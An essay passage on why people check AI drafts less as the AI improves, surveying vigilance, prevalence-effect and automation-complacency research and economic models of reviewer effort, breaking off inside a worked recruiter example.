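# How people check AI work less as it gets better

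## What reviewing an AI draft involves, and when less of it does harm

Human review of AI output means having a person check it before anyone relies on it. Doctors check drafted replies to patients, engineers check proposed code, lawyers check briefs, and recruiters check assessments of applicants. Review depends on the person finding the AI's mistakes. This becomes less reliable as the AI improves, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to look less hard for the next one. Psychologists found the same problem decades ago in factory inspectors and operators of automated equipment, and economists have since asked how much checking is worth doing.

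Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, with 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, a doctor sent two thirds of those four without correcting the problem, and only one of the 20 corrected all of them. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

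The study used a single AI error rate, so it cannot show whether the same doctors would have checked a worse AI's work more carefully. It does give figures for a few terms that people often confuse.

A *draft* is anything an AI produces that a person should check before use, such as text, code, a recommendation or a classification. *Review effort* is the work the person puts into checking it. Researchers measure it in time, clicks, sources opened or figures looked up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), for example, a draft gives revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, so checking every line takes nine lookups in the companies' filings. The *error rate* is the share of drafts that contain a mistake before anyone checks them, which for the doctors was four in 18, or 22%. The *catch rate* is the share of mistaken drafts whose mistake the reviewer finds, which for the doctors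 was about a third. An *escaped error* is a mistake that remains after review. The average doctor let through between two and three, so about 15% of the finished messages contained one.

Reviewers usually catch more errors when they put in more effort, but extra effort doesn't guarantee it. A doctor can read a reply slowly and still miss an omission, because nothing on the page shows what was left out. Careful review also takes time, sometimes a lot of it. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI-written replies with real ones. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than they would have spent writing the replies themselves. When that happens, a doctor can save time only by editing less than the drafts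 need.

### The arithmetic of escaped errors

One identity connects the three rates:

escaped-error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

It assumes that a reviewer who finds a mistake corrects it without adding new ones, and it gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong dose. It is exact under those assumptions. Suppose a reviewer starts with an AI that makes a mistake in 10% of its drafts, then switches to a better one and checks less.

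| | Error rate | Catch rate | Escaped-error rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, careful reviewer | 10% | 80% | 2% | 20 |
| Much better AI, relaxed reviewer | 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 14 |
| Somewhat better AI, very relaxed reviewer | 4% | 20% | 3.2% | 32 |

The person in the second row has become a far worse reviewer, catching six of 20 mistakes where the careful reviewer caught 80 of 100, but the client still receives better work. In the third row, the AI has also improved, by more than half, but the client receives worse work than at the start.

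Finished work gets worse only if the share of mistakes the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Between the first row and the second, the share missed rose from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5, but the error rate fell by a factor of five, so the finished work improved. Between the first row and the third, the share missed quadrupled while the error rate fell by a factor of only 2.5, so the finished work got worse.

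The harm from less careful review is limited, because at worst the reviewer misses every mistake. Once the AI's error rate falls below the rate at which errors used to get past the reviewer, 2% in the example, the client receives fewer errors than before even if the reviewer stops reading. Careful reviewers have the most room to get worse. Someone who catches 80% of mistakes misses 20%, so the share they miss can grow fivefold. The doctors in the simulation already missed two thirds, so their share could grow by half at most.

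The identity concerns rates, but a patient or client may care more about totals. If AI also increases the number of drafts, more errors can get past review even as the rate of escaped errors falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

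A fall in review effort or in the catch rate is therefore poor evidence of harm on its own. Having a human reviewer is also poor evidence that the work is safe. Practitioners who describe AI systems writing large amounts of code under human review can often report only how much code was written. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes such figures because they don't show how deep the review went, how many defects escaped, or whether the human review changed any verdict.

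Current models make advances in research mathematics but still sometimes fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated runs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for office work. The gap between the two scores still means that when a reviewer sees an AI get one case right, this is weaker evidence about the next, nearly identical case than most people would suppose.

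Small error rates also add up within a draft. If each figure has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 17% of drafts with nine figures will contain at least one wrong figure. A reviewer who judges the AI by individual figures and a client who judges it by whole documents can therefore both be right while holding very different views of its reliability.

### Two explanations for reduced checking

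When people check a better AI less, they may be using their time sensibly. Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*: stopping the search once the result is good enough, because searching further isn't expected to be worth the effort. If the chance that a check finds a mistake falls from one in ten to one in fifty as the AI improves, the check takes as long as before but is a fifth as likely to find a mistake. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who estimates the risk that a draft is wrong and does best to skip the check when that risk is below a threshold. A backlog raises the threshold by making each minute of the reviewer's time more valuable, so a busy reviewer sensibly accepts some drafts unchecked that an idle one would open, and spends less time on the rest. The best checking time also depends on how quickly extra effort finds mistakes.

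The other explanation is *vigilance failure*, in which reviewers miss mistakes they meant to look for, and had reason to, because their attention lapses or their expectations make them less likely to notice. They haven't decided to save effort. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews studies in which people watch for rare, unpredictable signals, and reports that they get significantly worse at detecting them the longer they watch. If rarity itself lowers the catch rate, an AI's remaining mistakes become harder to find as it improves, and a reviewer who spends as long as before will still miss a larger share of them.

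The two accounts differ in what they predict when somebody changes the conditions of the work.

A satisficing reviewer, who checks only until a draft seems good enough, will check more when the stakes rise, provided they would bear some of the extra loss. A reviewer whose attention has lapsed was already trying to catch errors, so higher stakes may make them spend longer on each draft but should change the share of errors they catch much less, especially late in a long session.

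Accurate information about the error rate should also lead a satisficer to check more or less, depending on what they believed before. Some reviewers *over-trust* the AI, meaning they believe its error rate is lower than it is. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to make this error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. These reviewers should check more once they learn the true rate. Those who overestimate the error rate should check less, and that drop in effort would be no cause for alarm. On the vigilance account, accurate information does little to help reviewers detect errors. It might even make detection worse, because learning that 49 drafts in 50 are fine strengthens a reviewer's expectation that the current one is fine too.

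Making checking quicker is an imperfect test of whether reviewers miss mistakes because they limit their effort or because their attention lapses. Reviewers who check only as much as seems worthwhile will check more claims when the source passage appears beside each one. They may still spend fewer minutes in total, so catch rate is a better measure than time spent. Quicker checking alone should not fix a lapse of attention. But a display that makes checking quick may also draw the eye to where a mistake would be, which would help a tired reviewer as much as one who is limiting effort.

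A more direct comparison holds reviewers' effort fixed. If they spend the same amount of time on the same sources and still miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, saving effort cannot fully explain the misses. Another possible explanation is that the mistakes a better AI still makes may be harder to see.

Both accounts can be true of one person within a minute. A doctor with 18 replies to approve might reasonably decide to save time by skimming the routine ones and reading closely any that mention medication, then read one of those closely and still miss a wrong dose. Checking less to save time can also leave a reviewer with a mistaken estimate of the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who stops opening sources stops finding the mistakes that would have been a reason to open them, so an estimate that was accurate when the habit began is unlikely to be corrected if the AI later changes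 or the work gets harder.

The conditions under which people neglect reliable machines do not show which account is right either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, finds that neglect occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Competing tasks strain attention, but they also give a sensible person good reason to ration it.

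### Whose costs count

People can check too little even if satisficing fully explains why they check less and every reviewer correctly judges how much checking is worth their effort. This is because the reviewer is seldom the person most harmed by a missed error.

Suppose a check costs $5 of a reviewer's time and always finds the mistake if there is one, and a missed mistake costs $500 in total. The check is worth making whenever the error rate exceeds 1%. But if the reviewer bears the full $5 and only $50 of the loss, with the client bearing the rest, the check is worth making for the reviewer only when the error rate exceeds 10%. If the AI improves from a 12% error rate to 4%, the reviewer stops checking, because a check now costs the reviewer more than it saves them. Mistakes then get through in 4% of drafts instead of none, so saving $5 per draft causes an average loss of $20. If the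 error rate then falls below 1%, the check is no longer worth making for anyone. The reviewer's incentive to skip the check therefore does harm only when the error rate is between 1% and 10%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the same thing from the reviewer's point of view, saying that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who intends to be careful, when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote. Professional discipline can make the consequence feel closer, though it works unevenly. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached conduct rules over a brief containing legal authorities invented by an AI, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said the filing had arrived at the last minute but still took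 responsibility for its errors.

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), an economics paper that does not involve AI, models people who can process only limited information and must choose which contingencies to think through in advance. They end up unprepared for a situation when it is improbable, when the right response to it has nothing in common with the right response in normal times, and when each person gains from acting as the others do. A rare bad draft among many good ones meets at least the first two conditions. Mackowiak and Wiederholt also compare the attention people choose with the efficient amount, which is the comparison an employer needs to make.

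*Complacency* means checking a reliable machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual criteria in the research literature: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some normative rate, and performance fails as a result. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore depends on the normative rate, which few studies of missed failures work out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to do so for a flight simulation with one automated task among several. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, which is odd from a satisficing point of view and presumably depends on the costs the model assigns. People working with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became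 more efficient over time, which does not fit the usual account of growing complacency.

Without a standard for how much checking is enough, the word "complacent" can become an accusation. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone who samples drafts at the best possible rate will still miss mistakes in the drafts they don't open, so a missed mistake does not by itself show that anyone checked too little.

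## Inspectors and operators of reliable machines, 1948 to 2014

Research on how people miss rare events began in the Second World War, when observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar scopes for blips from German U-boats. *Workload Transition* describes the observers as extensively trained and obviously motivated, but they missed more and more of the blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

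Mackworth (1948) turned the job into a laboratory task, the clock test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in regular single steps, and participants had to report its occasional double steps. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. They also took longer to respond, according to Noyes's history of the subject. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

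The double steps came as often in the last half hour as in the first, so Mackworth's result shows the effect of time spent watching, not what happens when events become rarer. Fatigue would explain why participants did better with shorter spells of work, with breaks and, for a while, on amphetamines. But they also did better when they received feedback, which gave them no rest. Feedback may have made them try harder, or corrected an impression that there was nothing to find. So even in this first experiment, it is hard to say how much of the decline came from failing attention and how much from reduced effort.

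### Rare defects and rare targets

Harris (1968), in *Effect of Defect Rate on Inspection Accuracy*, varied the share of defective items and found that inspectors caught a smaller proportion of the defects when there were fewer of them. According to *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*, quality engineers usually treated an inspector's error rate as constant, although many studies show that both missed defects and wrongly rejected items change systematically with the quality of the incoming items. Similarly, a manager who measures the proportion of errors reviewers catch in a poor AI's drafts cannot assume they will catch the same proportion in a better AI's drafts.

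It also limits how much a second inspector can add. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which each further stage of reinspection detects a smaller share of the remaining defects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are defective and the first inspector removes 80 of them. The second inspector receives 920 items, about 2% of them defective, and will probably catch less than 80% of the remaining defects.

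Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in visual search, using an artificial baggage-screening task. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

The share of targets that observers missed rose fourfold when targets became 50 times rarer, but the total number of misses fell by more than 90%. Observers let a target through in 3.5% of all images at 50% prevalence and in 0.3% at 1% prevalence.

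When targets are rarer still, the drop in detection can outweigh the drop in their frequency, so that more get through. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed searches for 78 illegal items and found that detection fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often an item appeared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time on 92% of occasions, but spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time on only 27%. If the two cut-offs are treated as typical frequencies, an item present in 1% of searches would get through in 0.08% of them, while an item almost seven times rarer, present in 0.15%, would get through in 0.11%.

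Those figures are averages over groups of items, so the calculation only illustrates what can happen. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may account for some of the misses. A reviewer who sees a particular type of AI mistake once a year would also have few chances to learn what it looks like. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, said that roughly one in 100 or 200 mammograms may show cancer, but any given marker of cancer can be ten times rarer.

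### Why rarity lowers the catch rate

Low-prevalence experiments tend to be long, because showing someone 20 targets takes 2,000 images at 1% prevalence but only 40 at 50%. The effect of tiredness could therefore be mistaken for an effect of rarity. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* tested this by having people look for two types of target, one distinguished by colour and the other by orientation. The overall rate of targets stayed constant while one type became rarer than the other. Observers missed more of whichever type was rarer. A general decline in vigilance cannot explain that, since it would have affected both types alike.

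A second candidate is a change in how ready the observer is to say "defect". Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates this readiness from the ability to tell good items from bad. Each item gives the inspector an impression of being more or less suspicious. Defective items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the inspector needs a cut-off. If *p* is the share of items that are defective and correct decisions cost nothing, the inspector does best to say "defect" when

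(likelihood of this impression from a defective item ÷ likelihood from a good item) > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

As defects become rarer, the right-hand side grows, and the inspector should demand stronger evidence. The table shows how large this effect is for an inspector who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and who finds defective items, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than good ones.

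| Share of items defective | Defects caught | Good items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

This inspector's eyesight, effort and concentration are the same in every row. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defects, the strict cut-off misses about 90 defects and wrongly rejects about five good items. Keeping the old cut-off would miss only 16 defects but reject about 1,570 good items. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the strict cut-off is the right policy, even though it lets 90% of the defects through.

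Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm, though. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, that difference cancels the effect of rarity when 1% of items are defective, and the inspector should go on catching 84% of defects. The harm done by a missed mistake therefore determines both whether a stricter cut-off is sensible and how much effort is worthwhile. But changing the cut-off is different from saving effort. A reviewer of AI drafts may read every line, find a figure slightly odd, and let it stand because the AI is nearly always right. Time logs would show no drop in review effort.

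Embrey (1976), in a thesis on industrial inspection, found that a version of signal detection theory fitted the performance of people inspecting photographs of nuclear particles. Results from visual search are consistent with this. When targets are rare, observers usually make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, according to Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. A poorer ability to tell targets from clutter would not by itself explain the drop in false alarms.

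Cox also describes the third mechanism, giving up sooner. Someone who finds nothing in a cluttered image has to decide when to stop searching, and observers stop sooner on empty images when targets are rare. This is a drop in review effort in the ordinary sense. In some tasks it may be no more than a habitual keypress. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes part of the effect, in some circumstances, to observers pressing the "absent" key too quickly. Observers can often catch such slips if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

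Several attempts to reverse the effect help to show how much each mechanism matters. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including pairs of searchers working together and a forced delay before responding. If early quitting were the whole problem, making people slow down should have helped, and it did not. The only change that raised detection of rare targets was to insert bursts in which targets were common and observers received feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made people readier to say "target" without improving their ability to see one. (Later experiments have tried planted test items, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.)

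Rewards can offset part of the prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, as we would expect if people economise on effort. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence, and people form expectations about frequency simply by doing the task.

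Attention is still part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 participants' minds wandered while they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people miss rare targets only because they deliberately save effort. It is easier to reconcile with the finding about relative rarity if mind wandering makes people miss targets in general and expectation determines which ones they miss most. People's minds may wander because the task seldom rewards concentration, which would make it hard to distinguish choosing to attend less from failing to attend.

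### Supervising a machine that seldom fails

Inspectors look directly at the goods, but from the 1970s onward, more and more operators in chemical plants and cockpits watched a machine that did the monitoring or controlling for them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what was left for these operators to do.

One job was monitoring. Drawing on Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so automatic alarms must do it. Someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators will not watch the alarms effectively if they have worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down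 numbers without noticing what they are. Measuring review effort by clicks or completed forms has the same problem.

Bainbridge's other argument would apply even to an operator who never tired. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person can, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly. For the same reasons, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear which of its decisions the operator should accept. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. Where people must check the details, Bainbridge thought the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

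People also become less able to check a machine when they seldom have to, because they retrieve knowledge less well when they rarely use it. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. This loss of skill is another reason for the catch rate to fall as a machine improves, even if reviewers spend as long on each decision and concentrate as hard as before.

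Bainbridge did not recommend making machines fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the machines. Distrust can also make performance worse. In a study Bainbridge cited from a 1980 talk by A. R. Ephrath, overall performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured what Bainbridge had described. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine detected and fixed system malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and step in. For some participants, the routine detected a constant 87.5%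 or 56.25% of malfunctions. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, against about 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. In a second experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied.

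The second experiment rules out the simplest reading, because it showed that people could see the failures and watch for them over a comparable period without the collapse that Mackworth's work might suggest. Having other tasks to do changed their performance. When the machine behaved the same way throughout, participants seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that needed their hands.

The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, not between good and bad machines, since the steady group included people whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions. The result therefore supports the claim that people monitor a machine less well when its behaviour gives them no reason to revise their opinion of it, which is narrower than the claim often drawn from it. An AI might have this effect if it improves smoothly, but might not if it changes abruptly with each new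 version.

Even the better routine in that experiment missed one malfunction in eight, which is a poor record for a safety system. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies that used a simulated flight task to examine how system reliability, monitoring complexity, trust and experience affect complacency. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) concluded that with highly reliable systems, complex tasks and extensive experience may severely impair an operator's ability to notice unanticipated states. On this evidence, experience with a machine that almost never fails mainly teaches operators to expect it to work, and may not help them catch more failures.

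Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments to study the effects of automating more of a task. More automation improved performance and tended to reduce workload while everything worked. When the automation failed, however, performance was worse and people had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from helping people analyse information to recommending or choosing what to do. An AI that drafts a reply or recommends a candidate is already past that point. But these experiments compared amounts of automation, and a machine can take over more of a job without becoming more accurate.

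### How often an instrument needs a look

People missed failures in all of these experiments. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000), and Moray again in 2003, objected that missing a failure is not enough to call someone complacent.

The objection rests on a theory that John Senders developed in the 1960s and that Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) explained and retested in *Visual sampling processes revisited*. Senders started from a theorem in communications engineering, under which a signal can be reconstructed from separate readings only if they are taken at a rate at least twice the highest frequency it contains. An instrument whose pointer moves with a bandwidth of *W* cycles per second therefore needs 2*W* looks per second, so a person who seldom looks at a slow dial is doing the job properly.

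Senders first had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, pressing a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. How often they looked at each dial rose almost perfectly linearly with its bandwidth, *W*. The slope was 2.44, close to the predicted 2. In four later experiments with six dials, the relation was again nearly linear but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61*W* looks per second. One possible reason is that people can see how fast a pointer is moving as well as where it is, which would halve how often they need to look, from 2*W* to *W*. The table applies these formulas to three of the six dials.

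| Bandwidth of dial | Looks needed per minute (2*W*) | Looks needed if speed is visible (*W*) | Looks per minute on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 0.12 Hz | 14.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.48 Hz | 57.6 | 28.8 | 28.4 |

By the strict standard, people looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as they needed to and at the fastest only half as often. By the looser standard, they looked at every dial about enough or more than enough. Neither result suggests that people naturally neglect sources that seldom change. Senders thought people may have rechecked the slow dials because they had forgotten their readings.

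Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 participants and a modern eye tracker, and got results close to the originals. Unlike Senders, they could also see what each pointer was doing when a person looked at it. How likely participants were to look at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer, and they did not look at the dials at fixed intervals. This makes sense, since a pointer close to its limit is more likely to cross it soon.

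Some evidence suggests that people weigh benefits against drawbacks when they do this. In three small experiments by Michael Fleetwood, which Eisma and colleagues describe, the time people spent looking at a dial depended partly on how many points a correct detection earned and how long they had to wait for a new dial to appear. An earlier model by Jaime Carbonell treats the instruments as a queue for the operator's attention. Each instrument's risk depends on how likely it is to cross its limit and how serious that would be, and it grows with the time since the last look. In this model, the operator should always look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

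Even an ideal operator can miss many failures if looking disrupts other work. Suppose a machine fails on average once every 30 minutes and shows each failure for ten seconds. Looking every ten seconds catches every failure but takes 180 looks per half hour. Looking every 20 seconds takes 90 looks and catches half. Each look therefore prevents, on average, 1/180 of the harm of a missed failure. If the disruption from a look does more harm than that, the best policy is never to look and to miss every failure. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, even an operator for whom looking was well worthwhile may do best to stop.

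Moray (2003) distinguished people who look too seldom from sceptics, who look too often, and called those who look about as often as they should "eutactic". Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people with steady automation detect fewer failures than people with changing automation. By Moray's distinction, this could mean that the first group checked too little, that the second checked too much, or both. Deciding between these requires knowing how much steering accuracy a detected failure is worth. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned such values and found that operators became more efficient. This seems at odds with Bailey's conclusion that long experience makes monitoring worse, but both can be true because an operator can spread glances more efficiently and still detect fewer failures.

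In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey agreed that calling people complacent requires a standard for how much they should have checked, and they pointed to experiments that had one. In work by Manzey's group, a computer diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and participants could call up readings to verify each diagnosis before acting on it. The experimenters knew which readings a full check required, so they could compare those with the ones each participant opened. Participants often opened fewer than they needed, and some followed a wrong diagnosis.

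These experiments answer part of the objection because they measure checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures. Their task is also much closer to reviewing a draft than watching a dial is. But their standard was complete verification, whereas Moray's was the best use of limited attention. Someone who has seen a long run of correct diagnoses and has other work waiting may reasonably open only some of the readings needed to verify the next one.

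Parasuraman and Manzey's other evidence is harder to reconcile with the objection. Some people who followed a wrong recommendation had already opened the readings that contradicted it. Eye-tracking studies of missed failures similarly found people looking at the relevant place without taking in what was there. A theory of how often to look does little to explain these cases, because the people had already looked. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore made attention central to their account, and treated neglect of a machine and uncritical acceptance of its advice as overlapping results of the same process. They also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove the neglect.

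The objection holds for failures that operators never looked at, unless someone can show that another look would have been worthwhile. Looking less often cannot explain why operators missed failures they did look at, though a stricter cut-off might.

### From noticing a signal to judging a draft

Mackworth's watchers had only a moment to see a double step. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such signals with the images that radiologists and baggage screeners examine, which stay in view until the person moves on. AI drafts also stay in view, so the half-hour limit applies to them less well than the prevalence effect does. When a reviewer decides to stop matters more than whether they were looking at the right second.

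In nearly all of this research, an attentive person who looked in the right place could recognise the target, but many mistakes in a draft can't be recognised just by reading it carefully. A sentence that cites a real court case for something the case does not support looks exactly like a correct citation until the reviewer opens the case. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's ability to tell good from bad depends partly on effort, whereas experiments with dials and X-ray images mostly held that ability fixed. Opening one source might show whether a citation is correct, while reading the draft attentively for twice as long might add very little.

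Senders's theory is also difficult to apply to AI work. A person can safely look away from a slow dial because the pointer's current position is a good guide to its position a second later. But a correct AI draft on one contract doesn't guarantee a correct draft on the next, and a fluent paragraph has no warning sign like a pointer moving slowly towards its limit. Reviewers can still check riskier work more often, but they must first know which parts of the AI's work tend to go wrong.

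By 2014, researchers had good evidence that even trained people miss a larger share of visible targets when the targets are rare, and that people with other work to do pay less attention to a machine whose reliability stays constant. They had much less evidence about mistakes that a person can find only by reasoning or by consulting another source. The laboratory tasks also made targets rarer without making them harder to recognise. When an AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and may also change in kind, so even an exact measurement of how rarity affects detection would not predict how many of them a reviewer will find.

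## A model in which a better AI leads to worse decisions, 2020 to 2022

Most psychologists who studied inspectors and operators wanted to know why people miss things. Economists assumed a person who never loses concentration and asked how much checking that person would choose to do. Even that person will usually check a better AI less, so the open question was whether the reduced checking could outweigh the improvement in the AI.

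In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) used a model to show that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. They adapted a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an organisation relies on a worker to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Searching harder makes the worker more likely to succeed but takes more effort. An AI also searches, and succeeds with probability *E*. If the AI makes the final decision, the worker's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to search. Athey and colleagues call AI quality and human effort "strategic substitutes".

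In the simplest example, a good project is worth 1 to the worker, and a search that succeeds with probability *e* costs the worker *e*²/2. If the AI succeeds with probability *E*, the worker does best to set *e* = 1 − *E*. If the organisation is equally happy with the worker's pick or the AI's, the chance that at least one of them finds a good project is *E* + (1 − *E*)². That chance is 100% without an AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 100% with a perfect one, so this organisation would rather have no AI than an imperfect one.

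The example is extreme, because a worker without an AI searches hard enough to succeed every time. Athey and colleagues also prove that a better AI always helps the organisation if the worker's favoured projects are of little use to it, or if the worker's effort changes little enough with the AI's quality. If effort changes a lot, the organisation may prefer a less reliable AI, or even an "antagonistic" one whose choices the worker dislikes and will work to prevent. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of biased hiring managers who read every application so that they can keep discriminating, because an unbiased AI would otherwise pick people they don't favour.

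In the basic version of this model, the AI either finds the right project or finds nothing. Someone reviewing an AI's drafts has a different problem, because the AI always produces an answer and is sometimes wrong.

### A recruiter who can pay to learn the truth

Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a model of that problem before testing the idea on professional recruiters. A candidate is good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. The AI gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1, with these probability densities:

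good candidate: *a*·*s*^(*a*−1)

bad candidate: *a*·(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)

The number *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* = 1, both densities are flat and the signal carries no information. As *a* grows, the signals of good candidates cluster near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0.

The recruiter knows *p* and *a*, sees the signal, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the candidate is good:

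P = *p*·*s*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The same signal is stronger evidence when it comes from a more precise AI. If half of all candidates are good, a signal of 0.8 implies an 80% chance that the candidate is good when *a* = 2, and a 94% chance when *a* = 3.

The recruiter can now decide based on the signal alone or examine the candidate properly. A correct decision gives the recruiter a payoff of 1. An examination always reveals the truth but lowers the payoff by *C*, which is less than a half. Examining is worthwhile only if the risk of a wrong decision without it is at least *C*, which means that P must lie between *C* and 1 − *C*.

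Suppose *C* is 0.1. The recruiter examines the candidate who has an 80% chance of being good and gets the decision right. With the better AI, the same candidate has a 94% chance, so the recruiter skips the examination and is wrong 6% of the time. This is *effort crowd-out*, in which seeing the AI's answer leads a person to gather less information of their own.

If the AI is worthless and *p* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, the recruiter examines everyone and makes no mistakes. The recruiter also makes no mistakes with a perfect AI, despite examining nobody. At every precision in between, some signals are strong enough that the recruiter skips the examination, and a few of those signals are misleading. Dell'Acqua therefore describes final accuracy as following a U shape as the AI's precision increases. The proof shows that accuracy is perfect at both ends and imperfect between them. The size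 and location of the dip depend on *p* and *C*.

### A worked example

Let *p* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1. The recruiter skips the examination when the signal is below a cut-off *c* or above 1 − *c*. P equals 0.1 at the cut-off, so *c* is 0.1 for *a* = 2, 0.25 for *a* = 3 and about 0.325 for *a* = 4. A good candidate gets a signal below *c* with probability *c*^*a*, and a bad one gets a signal above 1 − *c* with the same probability, so the final error rate is *c*^*a*. The recruiter examines a share (1 − *c*)^*a* − *c*^*a* of candidates.

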